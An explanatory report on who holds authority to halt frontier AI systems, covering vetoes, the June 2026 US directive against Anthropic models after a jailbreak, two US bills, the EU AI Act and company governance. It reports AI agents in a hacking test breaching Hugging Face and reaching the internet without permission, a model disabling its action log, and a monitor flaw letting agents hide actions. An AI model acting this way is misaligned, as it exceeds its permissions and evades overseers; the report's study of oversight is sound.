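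A veto leaves the default outcome in place. In March 2024, Russia vetoed a one-year extension for the experts monitoring sanctions on North Korea, and their mandate ended the next month. The sanctions remained in force because they have no expiry date, and any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto lifting them. Likewise, a single key-holder's refusal would end an AI halt that needs unanimous renewal but prolong one that lasts until all agree to lift it. The voting rules in proposed AI treaties involve the same choice of default.

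Renewals also give a reluctant member something to bargain with. From 2014 the Council allowed aid to enter Syria through four border crossings without the Syrian government's consent. After Russia and China vetoed longer or broader renewals, the Council cut the number to two in January 2020 and to one that July. Russia argued that aid should go through the government in Damascus. Other members could not easily tell how much of its position was principle and how much was bargaining, because either would lead to the same vote. A key-holder that refuses to halt an AI system unless a rival's system also stops would leave the others with the same uncertainty.

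When a veto blocks the UN Security Council, the General Assembly can take up the matter. Every member state has one vote there, and none has a veto. On 2 March 2022 the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but it can only recommend such action, and the war continued. A similar fallback for AI would need the power to order a halt as well as recommend one.

### Deputies, deadlines and emergency thresholds

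The table compares three common remedies using the earlier figures. Each of three key-holders votes to halt in 80% of dangerous cases and 5% of harmless ones, and is out of reach 10% of the time. The deputies in the table are as reachable and competent as the people they replace.

| Remedy | Unanimity: dangers halted / false halts | Two of three: dangers halted / false halts |
|---|---|---|
| None (silence counts as refusal) | 37% / 0.01% | 81% / 0.6% |
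| A named deputy for each key-holder | 50% / 0.01% | 89% / 0.7% |
| Silence counts as consent to the halt | 55% / 0.3% | 91% / 5.7% |
| One vote fewer in an emergency | 81% / 0.6% | 98% / 12.9% |

Deputies have little downside, because they add no votes and hardly any false halts. But they help only if whatever makes the key-holder unavailable doesn't also affect them, and if everyone knows in advance what they may decide. On 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney authorised fighters to shoot down hijacked airliners while President Bush was on Air Force One with unreliable communications. Both men said that Bush had approved this in an earlier call, but the 9/11 Commission found no documentary evidence of that call. The authorisation reached the regional air defence commanders at 10:31, almost half an hour after Flight 93 had crashed, and they did not pass it on to the pilots. A written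 rule for when a deputy takes over would at least remove the doubt about authority.

A stronger measure is to count silence as consent. NATO does this for some decisions, passing a draft unless a member objects before a deadline. For an AI halt, the law would have to specify that silence counts as support for halting, since a developer would prefer it to count as support for continuing. The method works better when all key-holders must agree than when only two of three must, because under the two-of-three rule it makes false halts almost ten times as common. An attacker could also cause a halt by cutting off the key-holders, and a timid official could let one happen without taking responsibility. Requiring proof that each key-holder received the request would reduce the first problem but not the second.

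Legislators can deal with empty seats by leaving them out of the count. The U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination*, which governs the seizure of failing financial companies, requires two-thirds of the board members "then serving". A vacancy therefore doesn't count as a vote against, but a serving member's failure to vote still does, even if that member is just asleep.

Lowering the threshold in an emergency can overcome a key-holder's objection, which deputies and deadlines cannot, so it helps a unanimity rule much more than they do. But it is hard to decide who may declare an emergency. If all the key-holders must agree that there is one, they can deadlock over that instead. If any one of them can declare it, and one vote is then enough, any key-holder can order a stop alone at any time, just as under the any-one rule.

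A time limit makes an emergency power to halt AI less risky, if someone enforces it. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, an American president who sends forces into hostilities without approval from Congress must generally withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress agrees. In 2011 the Obama administration continued air operations over Libya beyond the limit, arguing that they did not amount to hostilities. The limit on an emergency AI halt would be easier to enforce, because the developer would want to restart its model as soon as the halt expired. But if extending the halt requires the agreement of the same key-holder who opposed it, the deadlock returns when the time runs out. The emergency power would then have given a few days to find evidence that changes that key-holder's mind.

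## What happens when one government official holds the power?

If one official can order a halt alone, there is no risk of deadlock, but the decision depends on that official's judgement and motives. The clearest case so far came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models and the company withdrew them worldwide.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

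At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so an export rule can apply inside an office in California. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

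The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had not published the letter when lawyers examined the case in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Most public information about the government's reasons therefore comes from Anthropic. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

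Anthropic complied but objected. The government had described its evidence only verbally, and the jailbreak the company had seen was narrow and exposed minor flaws. Other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases across the industry. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

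The models came back in stages. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) reported that the department's letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. So the model with fewer safeguards returned first, to users the government had approved. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic restored access, nearly three weeks after withdrawing it.

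By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The department dropped its licence requirement after the company agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's own list of commitments includes early government access to powerful new models and a significant allocation of computing power for government testing and research.

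### Was it a false halt?

Anthropic's tests suggest that withdrawing Fable 5 prevented little or no harm, because the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But the company had an interest in these conclusions, and the government's own assessment is not public.

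The directive looks more reasonable from the position of an official on 12 June. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the same abilities, and researchers had bypassed one within days of the release. Nobody could yet be sure whether this was a minor gap or the first of many. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities. If failing to halt would do far more damage than halting needlessly, it can make sense to halt first and investigate afterwards, even when the alarm is probably false.

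This argument justifies a halt of a few days better than one of nearly three weeks. The main factual question was whether other models could do the same thing, and Anthropic said in its statement on the first day that it had already checked this. Government testers would have needed time to confirm the answer, but probably not eighteen days.

Part of the delay may reflect wider aims. Bove (2026) reports in *Fortune* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. A department spokesman, Benno Kass, described the work as keeping America the global leader in AI while safeguarding its security. Some of Anthropic's commitments, such as computing power for government research, also do nothing to close the jailbreak. The company presents these commitments as a mixture of existing work and its own new proposals,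 and they may be useful. But an official who alone decides when a halt ends can ask for concessions unrelated to the danger, and a company losing sales every day is in a poor position to refuse.

An official can also use this power without issuing an order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A request has no legal force, but a company that has seen a rival lose its newest products may treat it as a command, and it would have no order to appeal.

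Even with an order, Anthropic might have had little recourse. If the directive relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as the directive's name suggests, the law that courts ordinarily use to review agency decisions would mostly not apply.

### Two bills that would create an emergency power

On 23 July, members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced two bills that would write a power to halt AI into law. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, is sponsored by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Its section 8 covers emergency orders. The table compares the versions that the sponsors released, dated 13 and 22 July.

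| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Whom the secretary must consult | Secretary of Commerce and Director of National Intelligence | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Developers covered | At least $500 million in yearly revenue from a system that cost over $100 million in computing | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
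| Activities covered | Running the model and giving users access; training is not listed | Development, deployment and internal use |
| Duration | No limit | 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days for a final one, renewable |
| Appeal to the secretary | Petition within 48 hours; answer due within 5 days, and silence means refusal | Request for a hearing within 10 days; ruling due within 30 |
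| Appeal to the courts | Within 60 days of the order | Only after a final order, except on constitutional grounds |
| Maximum penalties | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations |

Both bills require the secretary to consult others but not to get their agreement. The FRONTIER Act says explicitly that consultation does not make the secretary's power depend on the under secretary's agreement. Each bill therefore creates one new key-holder with sole authority over government orders.

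The triggers differ mainly in timing. The Kill Switch Act applies only after a covered incident, in which a system resists a lawful shutdown, hides its abilities or actions from monitoring, pursues a goal its developer did not intend, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behaviour. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act before any harm occurs. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as an unsupervised cyberattack or help with a weapon that is not otherwise publicly available.

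Neither trigger fits the June case well. The Amazon researchers persuaded the model to help them, and nobody reported that it had resisted a shutdown or harmed anyone, so there was probably no covered incident. If Anthropic is right that other public models offered the same help, there was no catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act either. The secretary could still have issued a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and allows up to 45 days to investigate.

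The Kill Switch Act also excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or other structured testing. In the earlier example of the model that switched off its action log, the secretary could not have acted, because the model did this during a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the same problem with the Hugging Face breach, which began inside an evaluation of an unreleased model. OpenAI had disclosed the breach two days before the bill was introduced. Developers need some exclusion for testing, or they would have a reason to avoid tests that reveal dangerous behaviour. An exception for incidents that spread beyond the test environment would solve most of this problem.

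The bills also treat an official's inaction differently. Under the FRONTIER Act, a halt ends unless the secretary makes a new finding. Under the Kill Switch Act, it continues until the secretary or a court lifts it, and ignoring the developer's petition legally counts as refusing it. But the Kill Switch Act lets the developer go to court immediately. The FRONTIER Act makes the developer wait for a final order, which could take 45 days, so a halt as long as the one in June could begin and end before any judge looked at the evidence.

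The Kill Switch Act has stronger provisions for carrying out a halt than the FRONTIER Act. It requires developers to maintain the ability to shut down, and it requires the government to verify by audit, inspection or other means that they have obeyed, which Perez found missing from the EU's AI Act. The FRONTIER Act relies more on punishment. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it might accept a fine of $20 million a day to keep operating. Its executives would find a prison sentence harder to accept.

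By late November neither bill had become law. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before its term ended on 3 January, when unpassed bills lapse. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary of the bill, which would let states keep stricter laws, but a week later she had not published new text. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees bipartisan interest in frontier AI rules but thinks divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

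### Who decides in the European Commission?

The European Union already has such a law. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although the Act calls this a request, a provider that fails to comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026.

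The article requires a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk before the Commission can demand measures to reduce that risk. It requires only that withdrawing a model be necessary and appropriate. It sets no expiry date. All the stops it lists concern the market, so it gives the Commission no clear power over training or over a model that a company uses only internally.

The AI Office, part of the Commission's digital policy department, does the preparatory work. It can evaluate a model after consulting a board of national representatives, and it can hold talks with the provider before the Commission requests anything. But the AI Act gives the final decision to the Commission, which has 27 members, one from each EU country. The EU treaties require a majority, so at least 14 members must agree.

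This is formally a threshold rule, but the members adopt many decisions by written procedure, in which silence counts as consent, as it does at NATO. They can also empower one commissioner to take routine measures in their name. Withdrawing a leading AI model would be hard to describe as routine, so the other members would probably at least see the draft. Even then, most of them would depend on the AI Office for evidence. The arrangement protects much better against a single commissioner with bad motives than against a mistaken technical assessment.

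### Officials who abuse the power, and officials who won't use it

An official who alone can halt frontier AI may halt a safe model for political or commercial reasons, such as helping a rival company, punishing a critic or obtaining concessions. The official may also refuse to halt a dangerous model because of ties to the industry or because the government depends on the model. Outsiders may struggle to tell either form of capture from an honest mistake.

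Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Defense Department made it easy to suspect the first form in June. The company did not allege this in its statements and called the directive a misunderstanding. But outsiders can't compare the government's stated reasons with its evidence while the order remains unpublished.

If a second office must agree to a halt, it guards against an official who would abuse the power, but not against one who is reluctant to use it. Letting the second office order a halt alone reverses this. Withstanding either form of capture takes at least three key-holders, two of whom must agree, as the count of captured key-holders showed.

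Those three would also need separate interests, which the officials in the American bills lack. The president can dismiss the secretaries of Commerce and Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence. The under secretary in the FRONTIER Act would owe the job to the secretary who must ask for advice. So even if the bills required these officials to agree, a president could probably get them to approve or block a halt.

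The under secretary may also be too busy to advise well on emergency orders. An online critique, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, lists the new office's other duties under the bill, which include licensing independent evaluators, reviewing reports of safety incidents and revising the thresholds that determine which developers the law covers.

Lawmakers have given more thought to an official who abuses the power to halt AI than to one who is reluctant to use it. Under the FRONTIER Act, an independent evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary "may" then issue an order but has no duty to do so, or even to reply. The secretary must publish final orders and send every order to Congress, but the bill doesn't require the secretary to report a decision not to act.

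The courts would be unlikely to make the official act either. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should generally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A developer could challenge an unjustified halt, but people who feared a model was dangerous would have much less chance of challenging a decision not to halt it.

A clause in the FRONTIER Act worsens this problem by making section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This prevents officials from using other laws to avoid the bill's safeguards, but it also means that no other federal agency can step in on that ground if the Secretary of Commerce refuses to act. The clause binds only federal officials, so a state with its own emergency power, as in the Californian proposal, might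 still be able to order a halt.

The clause might not have prevented the June directive, because it covers only actions that rest substantially on imminent catastrophic risk. A department that cited a lesser threat to national security could argue that the clause did not apply. The safeguards would then protect developers more in the gravest cases than in milder ones, which is the opposite of what most people would want.

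To address reluctance among officials, Congress could require the secretary to answer every warning from an evaluator in writing within a few days and to send refusals to the committees that receive the orders. This would not force a halt, but a secretary who had to sign a refusal might read the evidence more carefully.

### Would proportionality, expiry and review be enough?

Some critics object to giving officials this power at all. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, made the general case in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He thinks innovation should be allowed by default, and that anyone who wants to stop it should have to show that serious harm is likely. If governments base policy on hypothetical worst cases, he argues, many of the best cases will never happen. For AI, the concern is that officials may order too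 many halts, because they are blamed for disasters they fail to prevent but rarely for useful products that never reach anyone.

Supporters of the bills reply that the danger has already appeared. In August, Rep. Ted Lieu's office quoted him as saying that advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorisation (*‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bills also contain three main safeguards against excessive halts: proportionality, expiry and review.

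The Kill Switch Act limits the secretary to action proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes responses ranging from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown. The June case shows that limiting the order is not enough if the developer can only carry out a broad one. The act partly addresses this by requiring developers to be able to suspend particular accounts, users and patterns of use. It doesn't require them to know a user's nationality, so an order like the one in June could still have the same result.

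Expiry limits the damage from a false halt, as in the earlier example of a halt lifted after one day, but the time limits in the FRONTIER Act are fairly long. A provisional order followed by a final one could last 135 days before the secretary had to make a new finding, with no limit on the number of renewals. A frontier model may have only a few months before competitors overtake it, so even a temporary halt could cost the developer much of the model's commercial value. The bill does prevent the secretary from issuing successive provisional orders on the same facts. It also requires each order to state the conditions for ending it, and the secretary must lift the order once they are met. These requirements would make it harder for an official to add unrelated demands during negotiations, though the official could write such demands into the conditions from the start.

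In the first stage of review under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary must show the developer the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it. But the secretary also makes the final ruling or chooses the officer who conducts the hearing. After a final order, a federal court can set it aside only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. Under this standard, judges mainly ask whether the secretary considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons, without deciding for themselves whether the model is dangerous. They are therefore more likely to catch an official who has no plausible explanation than one who has found a respectable reason for a political decision.

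Rules on proportionality, expiry and review restrain an official who wants to order a halt, but they don't help when an official should order one and won't. Someone else then has to be able to act, as national aviation regulators could in 2019.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed soon after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases, one faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software repeatedly pushed it down. The software relied on one sensor at a time, without the confirmation from a second sensor that reactor designers insist on.

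The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft and was its main regulator. But any other country's regulator could also ban it from that country's airspace.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 March 2019 | China and Indonesia ground the aircraft. |
| 12 March 2019 | Britain, the European Union's aviation agency, India, Singapore and Australia suspend flights. The FAA says it sees no basis for a grounding. |
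| 13 March 2019 | Canada bans the aircraft, and the United States grounds it later that day. |
| November 2020 | The FAA allows it to fly again. |
| January 2021 | The European agency allows it to fly again. |
| December 2021 | China sets out the changes needed for its return. |

Other regulators guarded against a slow FAA in March 2019 by grounding the 737 MAX up to two days sooner. This protected passengers in their own airspace and probably made the American position harder to defend. The FAA said it changed its mind because new satellite data and evidence from the wreckage linked the two crashes. That explanation is plausible, since Canada's transport minister also cited satellite data. No 737 MAX crashed in the United States during those days, so the delay caused no deaths there.

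For more than four months after the Lion Air crash, no regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault and waited for Boeing to change the software. In a December 2018 analysis, the agency estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it, but it let the aircraft keep flying. If any regulator had grounded the 737 MAX in Ethiopia during this period, the second crash would not have happened.

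Having many regulators did not help because they were relying on the same evidence. Most had largely accepted the FAA's certification instead of repeating the work, and the FAA had delegated much of that work to Boeing employees. This was a common-cause failure like those in reactor protection systems. In its 2020 final report, the House Transportation Committee blamed mistaken assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and badly inadequate oversight by the FAA. After the second crash, regulators could see the danger without help from Boeing or the FAA, and most acted within three days.

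The regulators were more independent when they decided whether the aircraft should return. The European agency carried out its own review and approved the aircraft two months after the FAA. China approved it about a year after the FAA, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023. Some observers suspected that trade tensions with the United States contributed to the delay. Even if they were right, the aircraft could still fly elsewhere, and most of the cost fell on Boeing and Chinese airlines.

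An AI halt ordered in one country can affect users in others. The June directive took Fable 5 away from users worldwide because the developer was American. If an American official abuses the power, a regulator in Europe can't restore the model. If the American official refuses to act, the Commission can withdraw a released model from the European market, as the European agency did with the aircraft. But it can stop a training run in California only by making the company fear losing its European customers.

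For released models, a second regulator adds protection if it does its own testing. The AI Office has the legal power to evaluate a model, but it would need enough staff and access to find a danger that the developer and the American government had missed. If it relied on the developer's test results, it would be in the same position as the regulators who accepted the FAA's certification.

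## Who can order a halt inside an AI company?

A developer usually sees signs of danger in its own model before any regulator does. But an on-call engineer, a safety team, the chief executive and the board may all have a say in whether to stop the model, and they may disagree. The leading companies have published rules about who approves a release, but those rules are less clear about who can stop a training run or an internal test. Most of the company halts in 2026 were halts of training runs or internal tests.

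### Who decides, who advises and who can block

| Company | Who decides | Who advises | Who else can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate | Safety Advisory Group | The board; its Safety and Security Committee, for releases |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) | Internal and outside experts | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in special cases |
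| Google DeepMind | Launch Review forum, for model releases | Responsibility and Safety Council | A corporate governance body, if it rejects the safety case |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous abilities, such as hacking, into levels. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model at the Critical level needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, can approve or reject the recommendation. The group is only consulted, so its disagreement doesn't stop a model's development or release.

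The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power. Peters reports in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* that in 2024 OpenAI gave the committee authority to delay launches. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the committee, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, left it at the time of the change.

In October 2025 OpenAI committed to preserving this authority in promises to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. It needed them not to object while it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI promised that the committee would belong to the foundation and could require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds allowed the release. It also promised that the corporation's directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests,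 when deciding on safety and security.

OpenAI comes close to the any-one rule for releases. The chief executive can decide not to release a model, and the committee can stop a release he wants. The commitment is vaguer about training and internal use, although the power to require safety measures may be broad enough to cover them.

The committee's main weakness is its reliance on management for evidence. According to Peters, the company's leadership briefs it on the safety evaluations of major models. If the committee sees only what management shows it, it will tend to share management's mistakes, as other aviation regulators shared the FAA's. Outsiders also can't tell how often the committee has asked for a delay. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could, but he declined to say whether it ever had.

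OpenAI's arrangements were also changing in August 2026. The company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An AI-generated summary, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), reports that OpenAI had dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and given its duties to other groups. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and several other senior safety staff had recently left. Others may well have taken over their jobs, but new advisers usually have less standing to tell a chief executive to stop.

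Anthropic's equivalent policy is its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the version in force in May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, so neither decision-maker was independent of the business. Staff could report breaches anonymously, but that is less power than the stop-work authority that offshore workers have.

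Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, requires more agreement in one situation. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. Either body can therefore block a decision to proceed that relies partly on the argument that rivals have already created much of the danger.

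The Trust began as five people with no financial interest in Anthropic. According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 post, it was due to gain the power to elect a majority of the board within four years. This power gives it influence over every decision, but replacing directors is too slow to be a good way to stop a training run that is under way. The Trust can also lose its powers, because Anthropic's original design lets a large enough supermajority of shareholders change them without the trustees' consent.

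Google DeepMind's rules mostly concern launches. Google (2026) says a Launch Review forum approves model releases. Under the company's safety framework, a model that reaches a critical capability level also needs a safety case, a structured argument that severe risks are acceptably low. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* reports that an "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve this case before general release. The Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by two executives, reviews research and projects. Another council includes Google's senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet, but its power over any particular launch is unclear. An online analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section in the April 2026 version thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgement.

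### From the first warning to the halt

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report, and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Detection or decision |
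|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the affected software repository offline. |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume. |
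| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has detected and removed an intruder. It doesn't know whose model was responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, informs Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation. |
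| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. |

Hugging Face, an outside firm, stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. Hugging Face had no authority over the model, but it controlled the systems the agents had entered.

The decision of 27 June is the clearest missed chance to halt. The responders had already found the message board and linked it to the evaluation. Yet when the repository failed a week later, the leaders handling that incident did not know about the board or grasp its importance. OpenAI's account does not suggest that anyone wanted to stop the run but could not get enough others to agree. The people who saw the evidence underestimated it and did not pass enough of it on. Like the crew on the Deepwater Horizon, they also had an innocent explanation available,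 since unusual network activity is less alarming during a hacking test.

OpenAI took days to fully stop the models after deciding to do so. It reported that every workload using that family of research models had shut down by 23 July, then found another saved copy in light use and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart, which implies that the old rules were unclear. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the most specific change. If monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses what seems to have been the default on 27 June,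 when staff needed a reason to stop.

OpenAI doesn't explain what happens if the three teams disagree. Suppose each team wrongly dismisses 20% of real dangers and correctly dismisses 95% of false alarms, and they judge independently. If any one team can dismiss the alarm, the activity stops in only 51% of dangerous cases. If all three must dismiss it, the activity stops in 99% of dangerous cases and after 14% of false alarms. Pausing one run usually does little harm compared with a break-in, so it would be better to require all three to dismiss the alarm, which would give each team the power to order a halt.

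Under this rule, dangerous activity could still continue for an hour after the monitor detects it, because the monitor is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes and the teams then have 30 more. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown with no human involved. This would remove the delay, but the halt would then depend entirely on the monitor.

OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it reached that conclusion in hindsight, when it already knew what to look for. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), two outside reviewers, the AI evaluation non-profit METR and the research group Redwood Research, found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI also says monitoring uses about 20% as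 much computing power as the work it watches, which gives the company a reason to limit its coverage.

### The halts that companies ordered in 2026

Several of these halts involved reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at a task. The table leaves out the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models, because the government ordered it.

| Date in 2026 | What stopped | Who decided | How long | Who approved the restart |
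|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 19 July | OpenAI's hacking evaluation, then all work on the research model behind the break-in | OpenAI; no individual named | Model still locked away in late August | No restart reported by then |
| From late July | Use of OpenAI's frontier models in research clusters, if they could run code or reach the internet | OpenAI; no individual named | Limited use returned fairly quickly, the rest case by case | Not disclosed |
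| From 7 August | Work on OpenAI's Astra model that did not meet stricter security rules | OpenAI, under its framework | Much of it still paused on 18 August | Not disclosed |
| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release | OpenAI; no individual named | Two weeks | Not disclosed |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | OpenAI; no individual named | Start date not given | Not disclosed |
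| Announced 31 August | Anthropic's external hacking evaluations and its riskier training environments | Anthropic | Several weeks for the training environments | Not reported |
| September | Training, evaluation and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI; no individual named | About 11 days, to 1 October | Not disclosed |
| Reported 28 September | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Open-ended | No restart reported |

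These halts show that a company will sometimes stop its own work at considerable expense. OpenAI says the new security standards caused great cost and delay to its research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the August pause was the first time the company had paused aspects of development over safety. The September halt came after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

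The record offers almost no evidence about which internal rule works best. OpenAI's announcements do not name the person or committee that ordered each halt or approved each restart, and its two main announcements about the August halts do not mention the Safety and Security Committee. Altman may have decided alone or followed his advisers, or someone may have objected and been overruled.

The halts were also partial. While OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, smaller-scale training continued, and some research had already resumed under tighter controls. This limited the disruption and may have made the decision easier. It also means nobody has seen a leading developer stop all its frontier work on its own initiative.

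OpenAI's release of Astra shows how much discretion a written policy leaves. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. According to Fortune, OpenAI's framework committed it to pausing development at that point. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model did meet the threshold and that its safeguards were now good enough. The company released Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

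OpenAI had some evidence for this. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, an earlier model without its production safeguards tried to attack surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. But the company designed the tests, interpreted the results and stood to gain from the release. A policy that requires a halt at a certain threshold is weaker than it seems if the same executives decide when the model has crossed the threshold and when the danger has passed.

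### When OpenAI's board removed its chief executive

A board that orders a halt relies on managers to obey. If they refuse, its main sanction is to replace them. OpenAI's board replaced its chief executive in November 2023, though not for refusing a halt, and he was reinstated less than a week later.

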